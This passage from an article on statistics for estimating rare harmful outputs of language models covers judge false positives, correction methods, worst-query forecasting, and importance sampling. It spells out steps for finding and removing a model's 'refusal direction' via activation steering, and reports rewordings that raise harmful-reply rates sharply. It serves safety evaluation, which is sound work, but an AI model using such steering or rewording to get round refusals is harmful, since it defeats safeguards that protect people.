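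Asking the judge several times helps only if its mistakes are random. Suppose every harmless response has a 1% chance of being flagged each time the judge reads it. Requiring at least two flags in three readings then reduces the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.03%.

Now suppose the 1% comes entirely from one topic that the judge always flags, such as advice on storing pesticides safely. Repeated readings would all give the same verdict, so majority voting would leave the false-positive rate at 1%. If half of the false flags come from that topic and half are random, a majority of three reduces the rate from 1% to about 0.51%, and further readings can't bring it below 0.5%. Majority voting can also make a false positive more likely for a particular response. If the judge flags a harmless response 60% of the time, a majority of three will flag it about 65% of the time.

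Judging more responses doesn't help either. It reduces the chance variation in the flagged rate, but that rate still includes the false positives.

A different judge may make different mistakes, but models often learn from similar data and can make the same ones. In the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built, at least four models had flagged each conversation, yet the human annotator considered about 22% of the conversations harmless. With tens of thousands of conversations to screen, the models could have agreed on some of these by chance, but their agreement clearly did not establish harm.

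### Why a search for high scores finds judge errors

Researchers often look for the worst response a model can give instead of a typical one. They try many prompts, or sample many responses to the same prompt, and keep the responses the judge scores highest. This collects responses that the judge scored too high by mistake, along with responses that are actually bad.

Judge errors add up over repeated samples, just as phrase-matching errors do. If the judge has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of flagging each harmless response, a perfectly safe model that answers each request 10,000 times will get at least one flag on about 63% of the requests.

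An automated search that learns from the scores can have even lower precision than random sampling. In the running example, about one flag in 12 is right if the researcher picks responses at random. But suppose the judge always gives the highest score to poems about explosions. Once the search finds these poems, it will produce more and more of them, because no real set of bomb-making instructions could score higher, and the precision of its flags will approach zero. Importance sampling carries a similar risk if researchers build the proposal distribution by looking for high scores.

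A search can still be useful if a person reads what it finds, since one real set of instructions proves that the model can produce them. But the share of searches that end in a flag doesn't measure how often the model causes harm.

### Published rates from real traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates low enough for false positives to matter. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These rates describe users rather than harm done by the model, but the same formula applies.

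The company warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events. In a footnote, it adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Axelsson introduced the problem with the same example. If a test for that disease is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

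OpenAI doesn't give the precision or the false-positive rate behind its figures. If the 0.01% is a plain flagged rate and the sensitivity is 0.9, it could reflect any of these situations:

| False-positive rate | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9,000 | 100% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 50% |
| 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 10% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0 | 0% |

Because q can't be below f, the false-positive rate can't be higher than 0.01%. The judge must therefore be right about at least 99.99% of harmless messages. This bound is still too loose to determine the base rate. If the false-positive rate is nine in 100,000 instead of five, the base rate is five times lower.

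Rates per user are even more sensitive to false positives than rates per message, because real cases tend to involve several messages from the same person, while false flags are more likely to be spread across many people. The same post estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose each person sends 50 messages a week, and a single flagged message is enough to count them. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 messages would account for only a tenth of the flagged messages, but it would wrongly flag about 0.05% of all users, which is roughly 70% of the published figure.

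The post also reports that an update to the model reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. The formula makes this figure more convincing. If the false-positive rate stayed the same, false flags made up at most 35% of the original flagged rate, since only 35% remained after the update, and the true reduction was at least 65%. The main doubt is whether the false-positive rate stayed the same, because the update changed how the model writes and could have made its harmless responses easier to recognize.

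Williams and colleagues report rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior in real ChatGPT traffic, using GPT-5 Thinking to judge the responses. For GPT-5.4, the rates range from 2.2 per 100,000 responses for reasoning about being in a test to 322 for made-up facts. For GPT-5, the judge flagged extremist content in only 0.1 per 100,000 responses. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations, so that rate can't represent more than one or two flags, and the judge's false-positive rate for that category was probably below one in 100,000. A judge can therefore be specific enough to measure some very rare events, at least when the category is narrow and ordinary conversations rarely contain anything similar.

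The study mainly aimed to forecast these rates before a model's release by having the new model respond to conversations from an earlier one. The forecasts followed the later rates closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the same judge produced both the forecasts and the later measurements. If a category contained no real misbehavior and the judge had a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, both rates would be about ten per 100,000, and the forecast would look accurate. The agreement is therefore evidence that the simulation works, but not that the flagged rates are close to the true ones.

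The company also publishes such forecasts when it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's responses don't violate the harassment policy, so about 47 per 100,000 would be flagged. For GPT-5.5, the figure is 56. The method is not nearly accurate enough to justify four decimal places. Williams and colleagues later forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4 using an improved simulation and measured 63.4 in real use, so the difference between the two models is well within the error of the forecasts.

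OpenAI says it uses these estimates mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than the last one. This is a reasonable use, because if both models have the same false-positive rate, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels it out. A single flagged rate, such as 47 per 100,000 for harassment, still includes the false positives and shouldn't be read as the rate of actual harassment.

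The GPT-5.5 report also covers coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use. A judge scored their behavior for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave a 3 to 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. To test the judge, OpenAI had it read 21 real transcripts that deserved a 3, ten times each, and it gave them at least a 3 in 97.6% of the readings. That sensitivity is high, but repeated readings of one transcript are little evidence of how the judge would score a different one.

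The report gives no false-positive rate for that score, and at 0.01% the false-positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. If the judge wrongly scores five in every 100,000 harmless cases as a 3, one model could have a true rate of five in 100,000 and the other a tenth of that, but their flagged rates would be about 0.0099% and 0.0055%, which both round to 0.01%.

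## Checking and correcting a classifier-based rate

To find the base rate behind a flagged rate, a researcher needs people to label some of the responses. The work has five steps:

1. Read the flagged responses and count the ones that are truly harmful.
2. Estimate the judge's false-positive rate on responses like those in real traffic.
3. Read a sample of the unflagged responses to look for harm that the judge missed.
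4. Correct the rate for both kinds of error.
5. Report the result with an interval.

### Reading the flagged responses

In the example, ten of the million responses are harmful, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 flags 109. If people read all 109 and label them correctly, they confirm nine. At two minutes per response, this takes less than four hours, while reading the whole million would take more than 33,000 hours. This two-stage review removes the false flags, so the confirmed count doesn't depend on the judge's false-positive rate.

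The count of nine is still subject to chance. If harmful responses occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for its average runs from about 4 to 17. If the average were 4.1, a count of nine or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 17.1, a count of nine or fewer would be equally rare. At 95% confidence, the judge therefore catches an average of about 4 to 17 harmful responses per million.

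The interval is too narrow if the nine cases are related. If they come from three conversations with three harmful responses each, the independent events are the three conversations. The interval is then about 0.6 to 8.8 conversations, or about 2 to 26 responses. A common remedy is to resample whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. To get an interval, the researchers redrew their 82 papers at random 10,000 times, keeping the pairs from each paper together. A chatbot study could similarly redraw users or conversations.

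Two-stage review gets harder when the judge flags too many responses for people to read. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the judge would flag 10,009 responses. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain no harmful responses about 39% of the time. A slower, more careful judge could screen the flagged responses first, but it would miss some harmful ones in addition to those the first judge missed. If each judge catches 90% of the harmful responses it reads, people will see only 81% of all harmful responses.

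### Measuring the false-positive rate

Once people have read every flag, they also know the false-positive rate. The judge wrongly flagged 100 of about a million harmless responses, a rate of one in 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. Nobody has to label the unflagged responses, since even a thousand missed harms among them would change this rate by only 0.1% of its value. The rate also comes from real traffic, so it can't be skewed by test cases that were too easy.

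Reading the next month's flagged responses would give a much narrower interval for the harm the judge catches than reusing this false-positive rate. Suppose the judge again flags 109 of a million responses. Subtracting the expected 100 false flags leaves nine, and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimate of ten harmful responses. But the 109 and the 100 each vary by about ten from chance alone, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 42.

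A better judge would make the subtraction safer. To keep false flags to a tenth of the base rate in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be at most one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about three million harmless responses with no false flags. People could run the judge on real traffic and read only the responses it flags. They would find about 27 truly harmful responses, which wouldn't count as false flags.

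If the judge's false-positive rate is one in 10,000, more data can't prove that it is lower. The researcher would have to measure it precisely enough to subtract it from the observed rate of harmful responses. Measuring it to within one in a million would take about 384 million harmless responses.

### Looking for harm that the judge missed

Confirmed flags include only the harm that the judge caught. In the example, the judge missed one harmful response among the 999,891 it didn't flag. A random sample of 3,000 of these has a 99.7% chance of containing no harmful responses. If it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the missed rate of one in 1,000, or about 1,000 harmful responses per million, which is a hundred times the estimate of ten per million.

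Together, the two reviews put the base rate somewhere between about four and 1,000 per million. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses, and reducing it takes a great deal of reading:

| Unflagged responses read, with no harm found | Upper limit on missed harm per million | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 hours |
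| 300,000 | 10 | 10,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 100,000 hours |

Measuring the sensitivity takes far less work on responses that people already know are harmful. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 0.82 to 0.95. Dividing the nine confirmed cases by these values gives between 9.5 and 10.9 harmful responses, so the uncertainty from the sensitivity is small compared with the uncertainty from the count itself.

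This narrow range depends on the known cases resembling those in real traffic. Someone had to find the known cases, perhaps with a similar judge or by trying familiar jailbreaks, so they will not include kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) state a similar assumption in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. Their upper limit on the share of attacks that a judge misses holds if the labeled attacks are a random sample of those the system will face.

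Their method also accounts for how developers often try several sets of instructions for a judge and keep the best. If a judge misses none of 300 labeled attacks, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. If the developer chose the judge's instructions from 20 candidates using the same 300 attacks, the limit doubles to about 2%.

### Sampling by judge score

Many judges give a score, and the responses just below the cut-off are the obvious place to look for misses. The researcher can read a large share of these and a small share of the rest, then weight each harmful response by the number of responses it represents. With 3,000 readings, the plan might look like this:

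| Judge's score | Unflagged responses | Number read | Weight of each harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 500 | 40 |
| Lowest | 977,891 | 500 | about 1,956 |

The weighted total is right on average because every response has some chance of being selected. If the missed response scored just below the cut-off, the readers are certain to see it, whereas they would have a 0.3% chance of seeing it in a simple random sample of the same size.

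The plan works well only if low-scoring responses are almost always harmless, and the sample can't establish that. If 500 sampled responses from the lowest group include no harmful ones, the group could still contain up to about 5,900, a weaker limit than a simple random sample would give. Some judges also give wrong scores with high confidence, as Yang and colleagues found when Llama Guard scored harmful replies presented as bad examples. User complaints or a very different judge could help find such cases, but finding none wouldn't prove that none exist.

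Shen and colleagues also use the judge's confidence to decide which responses people should label. They divide the responses into three groups of equal size and label more from the groups where the judge is less certain. This is reasonable for common failures, but a rare event needs much smaller groups near the cut-off. With a million responses, each of the three groups would hold about 333,000, and the few thousand doubtful responses would be only a small part of any group.

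### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sometimes nobody can read the flagged responses, for instance because users were promised privacy. The flagged-rate formula can then be solved for the base rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and has long been used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges and give a confidence interval.

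Suppose a researcher estimates f from a separate set of 10,000 harmless responses, in which the judge makes one false flag. With q = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, f = 10⁻⁴ and s = 0.9, the corrected rate is 10⁻⁵, which is the true rate. But the 95% interval for f runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. At the lower end, the corrected rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and at the upper end it is negative, which in practice means zero. The data are therefore compatible with any base rate from zero to about 12 times the true one.

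Getting the exact answer also took luck. A judge with this false-positive rate makes exactly one false flag in 10,000 only 37% of the time. It makes none another 37% of the time, which gives a corrected rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The other 26% of the time it makes two or more, and the corrected rate is zero.

The formula for the variance shows where the uncertainty comes from. If n is the number of judged responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people have labeled to test the judge, then approximately

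variance of p = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

With a million judged responses, 10,000 harmless labels and 100 harmful ones, the term for f is about 90 times the term for q and 110,000 times the term for s. The standard error is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 11 times the base rate, and judging more responses would hardly reduce this error.

Lee and colleagues' interval adjusts the counts to work better in small samples, partly by adding one imaginary false flag to the harmless set. Here that doubles the estimate of f, and the interval becomes zero to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. They also provide a rule for dividing a labeling budget between harmless and harmful cases. A balanced test set would waste most of the labels here, because the rule gives about 290 harmless labels for every harmful one, or more than 3,000 if it uses the true base rate instead of the flagged rate.

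*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately, because the variance grows as 1/J², where J is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, f. This is a serious problem for a judge that is close to guessing. Even with a high J, the correction can fail when harm is rare. The judge in the example has a J of almost 0.9, so dividing by J² raises the variance by only about 23%, but the correction still fails because f is ten times the base rate.

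The correction also assumes that both error rates are the same in the labeled set and in real traffic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* tested its judge on 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which the judge wrongly called similar. The study lists as a limitation its assumption that error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs. When the event is rare, even a small difference in error rates matters. If f were 1.1 in 10,000 in real traffic instead of 1 in 10,000, the extra false flags would equal the whole base rate.

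Given these problems, it may be better to have people label random responses and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate has lower variance than a rate based only on the same number of human labels. For a rare event, their condition requires f to be below about s(2s − 1) · p, which is seven in a million in the example. The judge's actual f is 14 times that. Even when they tested seven judges on a common outcome, which of two chatbot answers people prefer, none met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

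### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average error of the judge without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. People label a random sample of the judged responses, and the estimate is

flagged rate in the large set − (flagged rate in the labeled sample − harmful rate in the labeled sample).

Suppose the judge flags 8% of a large set. In a labeled sample, it flags 7%, while people find 5% harmful. The judge overestimates the sample's rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 8% − 2% = 6%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the 5% that people found and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's flagged rates in the two sets. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 5% + 0.5 × (8% − 7%) = 5.5%. The researcher chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

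Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with many randomly sampled labels, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any standard method can for yes-or-no labels. On human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons labeled, the 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. In some cases, intervals based on the raw judge verdicts never contained the true value.

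These are rates near 50%, and the lowest rate in their simulations was 10%. Their variance formulas give a rough idea of what happens in the running example, where the base rate is ten per million. The table assumes 10,000 labels for each method except two-stage review, and treats the judge's sensitivity as known for Rogan–Gladen:

| Method | Standard error per million |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 112 |
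| PPI | 101 |
| Random labels only, no judge | 32 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 30 |
| Reading all 109 flags | 3, not counting missed harm |

PPI++ barely improves on ignoring the judge. Only about one flag in 12 is right, so the best λ is about 0.08, and the judge's verdicts add little information. Labeling responses at random is also inefficient, since a random sample of 10,000 will contain no harmful response about 90% of the time. Two-stage review does better because people label the responses the judge flagged. Chen and colleagues sketch an extension in which the chance of labeling a response can depend on the judge's verdict. A researcher could then label every flagged response and a small share of the rest, which amounts to two-stage review with an audit of the unflagged responses.

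PPI also fails badly if the labeled set isn't a random sample. Suppose a researcher uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, and the judge misses ten of the harmful ones and flags none of the harmless ones. The judge's flagged rate in this set is then five percentage points below the harmful rate. PPI adds those five points to the flagged rate in real traffic and estimates that about 5% of responses are harmful, 5,000 times the true rate. Lee and colleagues showed this kind of bias in simulations where the base rate differed between the labeled and unlabeled data. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased as long as the judge's error rates were the same in both.

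### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen and colleagues combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge verdicts in another way. Their method chooses the values of p, s and f that make the counts observed in both sets most probable. The labeled set provides four counts, which are the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses among the harmful ones and among the harmless ones. The large set provides only the total numbers of flagged and unflagged responses.

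With few human labels, the best-fitting error rates can be far from the true ones. The method therefore restricts s and f to ranges calculated from the labeled set, which narrow as people label more responses. By default, each range is a 75% credible interval. The restriction can bias the estimate, but it also makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that fits separate values for groups of responses that differ in judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. These reductions are useful for ordinary evaluations but far too small to make up for a standard error several times the base rate.

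The lowest rate they tested was 1%, in a simulation with 10,000 judged responses and up to 100 human labels. Even with a judge that was right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless cases, the average estimate was about 2%, twice the true rate. With 100 labels, the typical error was nearly eight percentage points. One difficulty is that when the true rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

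The paper's analysis also shows that an error in f biases the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in s, or about 100,000 times as much at a base rate of one in 100,000. If the judge makes no false flags on 100 harmless responses, a 75% credible interval with equal tails puts f between about 0.13% and 2%, although the true rate in the example is 0.01%. Since the judge flags only 0.0109% of the million responses, the method would treat every flag as a false positive and estimate a base rate of zero.

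The lowest nonzero rate in Lee and colleagues' simulations was 5%, which is also far above the rates at issue here. All three methods may still be useful for rare events if researchers combine them with targeted labeling, but these tests don't show that.

### When reviewers disagree

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this in a footnote, where they assume that reviewers agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. But reviewers also make mistakes, and when the event is rare, their false positives inflate the count just as the judge's do. The harmless responses among the flags are also unusually hard to label, because they resembled harmful ones enough for the judge to flag them. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the 100 false flags, the count rises from nine to 14.

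Mistakes in the unflagged sample distort the estimate more. A reviewer who wrongly calls one harmless response in 1,000 harmful will find about three "misses" in 3,000 responses. Each represents 333 responses, so the estimate of missed harm rises to about 1,000 per million. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss before it enters the estimate. Mixing flagged and unflagged responses also helps, because reviewers can't defer to the judge if they don't know which responses it flagged.

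Two careful doctors may disagree on whether vague advice about a dose is dangerous without either making a mistake. Suppose three reviewers read the 109 flagged responses. All three call five of them harmful, exactly two call another four harmful, and only one calls another six harmful. The count is then five if all three must agree, nine if a majority is enough, and 15 if one vote is enough. Reading more responses would narrow the Poisson interval around each count, but only a more precise definition of the harm can reduce the threefold difference between the lowest and highest counts.

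### What to report

A summary of the running example might read: "The judge flagged 109 of a million responses, and reviewers confirmed nine as harmful (95% interval 4 to 17). They found no harm in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged responses, so the judge could have missed up to about 1,000 more." Unlike "ten per million", this lets readers see which part of the estimate is well supported.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes four lines to publish with any deployed judge. Only one of them describes the judge directly. It gives the rates at which the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, compared with human labels, with intervals that allow for several answers to the same question. For a rare harm, a report also needs the counts behind those rates, because "a false-positive rate of 0.01%" could mean one false flag in 10,000 cases or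 100 in a million. A complete report states:

- the event and the unit, with the judge's exact version, instructions and cut-off;
- how many responses the judge read, how the researchers selected them, and how many users and conversations they came from;
- the number of flags before any correction;
- how many flags people read, how they chose them, and how many they confirmed;
- the number of false flags and of harmless responses behind the false-positive rate, and whether those responses came from the same traffic and the same model;
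- how many unflagged responses people read, how the sample depended on the judge's score, and how many turned out to be harmful;
- the number and source of the harmful responses behind any estimate of sensitivity;
- the correction formula, its assumptions, and an interval that covers the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the flagged rate;
- the number of reviewers, what they knew about the judge's verdicts, how often they disagreed, and the result under each reasonable rule for settling disagreements.

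## Estimating the probability of harmful whole responses

Judging whether a whole reply is harmful takes hundreds of forward passes and provides no usable gradient, so researchers have developed other ways to estimate the probability of harmful replies. Jones and colleagues measure how often each query in a small set produces a harmful reply, then forecast that probability for the riskiest query in a much larger set. Angell and colleagues sample replies to one query at a time from a version of the model that refuses less often, then use importance sampling to estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies.

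### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, which rises as p rises:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They assume that, among the riskiest queries, the share with a score above s follows a straight line on a log scale:

ln Pr[ψ > s] = a·s + b, where a is negative.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives this assumption some support. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three kinds of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail with this straight-line form. The choice of the Gumbel over the other two rests partly on an analogy with the way a model's training loss falls as developers use more computation, so the main argument for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

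The Gumbel-tail method fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has p = 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest has p = 10⁻³. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. For the riskiest of 10,000 queries, −ln p should be about 5.18, so p is about 0.006. For the riskiest of 100,000, −ln p should be about 3.89, so p is about 0.02.

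In the first test, the event was the model producing the fixed sentence about a dangerous substance. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method forecast the highest risk from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

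The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With more data (1,000 evaluation queries), the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on the size of the larger set.

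### From fixed strings to sampled answers

The method needs only a probability for each query, so it also works when that probability comes from sampling replies and checking them. Jones and colleagues tried this with their keyword search of 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose the letter of a misaligned answer. The average errors for worst-query risk were:

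| Event | Largest set forecast | Error in orders of magnitude | Error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 90,000 queries | 1.7 | under 0.02 |
| Keyword in sampled replies | 10,000 queries | 0.17 | 0.12 or 0.17 |
| Answer letter | 90,000 system prompts | 0.06 | 0.05 |

(The paper gives 0.172 for the sampled replies in its main text and 0.12 in its appendix.)

The forecasts' error was ten times smaller for sampled replies than for fixed sentences when measured in orders of magnitude, but much larger when measured in probability. Neither comparison is fair, because the probabilities being forecast are so different in the two cases. If the worst query has a probability of 0.6 and the forecast is 0.4, the error is 0.2 in probability but only 0.18 orders of magnitude. If the true value is 10⁻⁶ and the forecast is 5 × 10⁻⁵, the error is negligible in probability but 1.7 orders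 of magnitude. The forecasts for sampled replies also covered a smaller range of set sizes.

Behavior frequency, the share of queries for which the keyword's probability exceeds a threshold, allows a better comparison. Forecasts of it were off by 0.80 orders of magnitude on average when the event was the keyword at its place in the fixed sentence, and by 0.76 when the event was the keyword anywhere in a sampled reply. Both errors are about a factor of six, so forecasting worked about as well when the probabilities came from sampled replies.

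The forecasts for sampled replies were also more accurate than assuming that the worst query in the larger set would be no worse than the worst one already seen. That assumption was off by 0.47 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.17 for the forecasts. When the riskiest query's probability of a harmful reply was below 0.5 in the small set but above 0.5 in the larger one, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

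Sampling adds an error that these tests can't detect. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and a researcher samples 100 replies to each. By chance, the highest count will probably be five or six matches, so that query will appear to have a probability of 5% or 6%. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest values, so it selects queries whose estimates are high by chance as well as those that are truly riskier. The experiment used the same kind of sampling to measure the "true" worst-query risk in the larger set, so that value would also have been too high.

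The model gives the exact probability of an answer letter, which avoids this problem. Jones and colleagues used 107 questions about misaligned actions. The small errors in the table cover many questions for which some system prompt had already made the misaligned answer likely. On questions where no system prompt had pushed that answer's probability above 0.5, the average error in probability rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve method. Forecasts of how many system prompts would push the probability above 0.5 were off by about a factor of 11, so exact probabilities did not make this measure easier to forecast.

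The researchers also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts under a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast identified the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Its accuracy was 79% in settings where the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

In these tests, the large set is at most 1,000 times bigger than the small one. The method also fails if the riskiest queries show no events. If the worst query in the small set produces a harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts, sampling 100 replies per query will almost certainly produce no harmful replies, so there will be no data to fit a line to.

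### A proposal built from the model itself

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure such low probabilities. Their proposal is the model itself, altered so that it refuses less often. The alteration, called activation steering, changes the model's internal vectors while it writes and requires no training:

1. Run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model and average its internal vectors for each group.
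2. Take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. This is a candidate for the *refusal direction* r. Repeat for different layers and token positions, and use a further 32 requests of each kind to choose the best candidate.
3. While the model writes, replace each internal vector h with h − λ(r · h)r. With λ = 1, this removes everything along the refusal direction. With a smaller λ, it removes only part.

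The researchers then sample k replies x₁, …, x_k from the proposal and have the judge give each a verdict h(x), which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate is

(1/k) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x | query) / q(x | query).

p is the original model and q is the proposal. Both generate one token at a time, so w(x) is the product of the per-token ratios.

For example, suppose the original model begins 1 in 1,000 replies with "Sure" and the steered model begins half of its replies that way. After "Sure", both models continue in the same way and give a harmful answer 80% of the time. They never give one after any other opening. Out of 1,000 replies from the steered model, about 400 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 400 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0008, which matches the true probability of 0.001 × 0.8. A thousand replies from the original model would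 probably include at most one harmful answer.

Real replies are harder because the two models differ slightly at every token, and the differences multiply. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights of 300-token replies vary so much that 1,000 weighted replies are worth only about 50 equally weighted ones. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways:

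- *Switching* lets the steered model write only the first few tokens, after which the original model finishes the reply. The later tokens have a ratio of 1 and drop out of the weight. If the switch comes after 20 tokens in the same example, 1,000 replies are worth about 820.
- *Mixing* draws each token from a blend of the two models, (1 − α)·q + α·p. No single token can then multiply the weight by more than 1/α, and the proposal can produce anything the original model can.

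Switching works because the opening of a reply often determines whether the model refuses. It would help much less with a reply that starts like a refusal and turns harmful 200 tokens later.

The researchers choose λ, α and the switching point by sampling replies under random settings, reweighting the ones the judge flags, and finding the settings under which those replies are most probable. They do this with 10% of the requests and use the same settings for all of them. Because the settings depend on the judge's verdicts, a systematic error in those verdicts also affects which replies the proposal produces.

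### Agreement with brute force

Angell and colleagues tested the method on all 313 StrongREJECT requests and five open models. Most estimates from 1,000 proposal replies were close to the share of flagged replies among 10,000 from the original model. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴, where 500 ordinary replies would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

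The saving in computation is probably smaller, since both the original and the steered model have to calculate probabilities for at least part of each reply. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

The comparison excludes requests for which brute force found no flagged replies. For Olmo-3-7B, that leaves only about 56 of the 313 requests. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about accuracy at probabilities far below 10⁻⁴ (one flagged reply in 10,000).

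Even at that limit, brute force is a poor standard, because a single flagged reply in 10,000 is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of more than 200. Excluding requests with no flagged replies also biases the brute-force rates upward. If a request has a true rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, there is a 26% chance that at least one of its 10,000 replies is flagged. The request then enters the comparison with a brute-force rate of at least 10⁻⁴, more than three times the true rate, so a correct importance-sampling estimate would look too low.

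The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, where the steering adds a vector for the trait instead of removing the refusal direction. The test used 20 leading questions for each trait, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size on both models tested, and its advantage was greatest for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

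### Rewording a query

Angell and colleagues then used the method to study wording, which would have taken far too many samples otherwise. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each request. It refused for four requests related to biological hazards, which left 309. The rewordings didn't use any jailbreak techniques, but many changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. These are the results for two of the requests:

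| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates is probably too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest rewording. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

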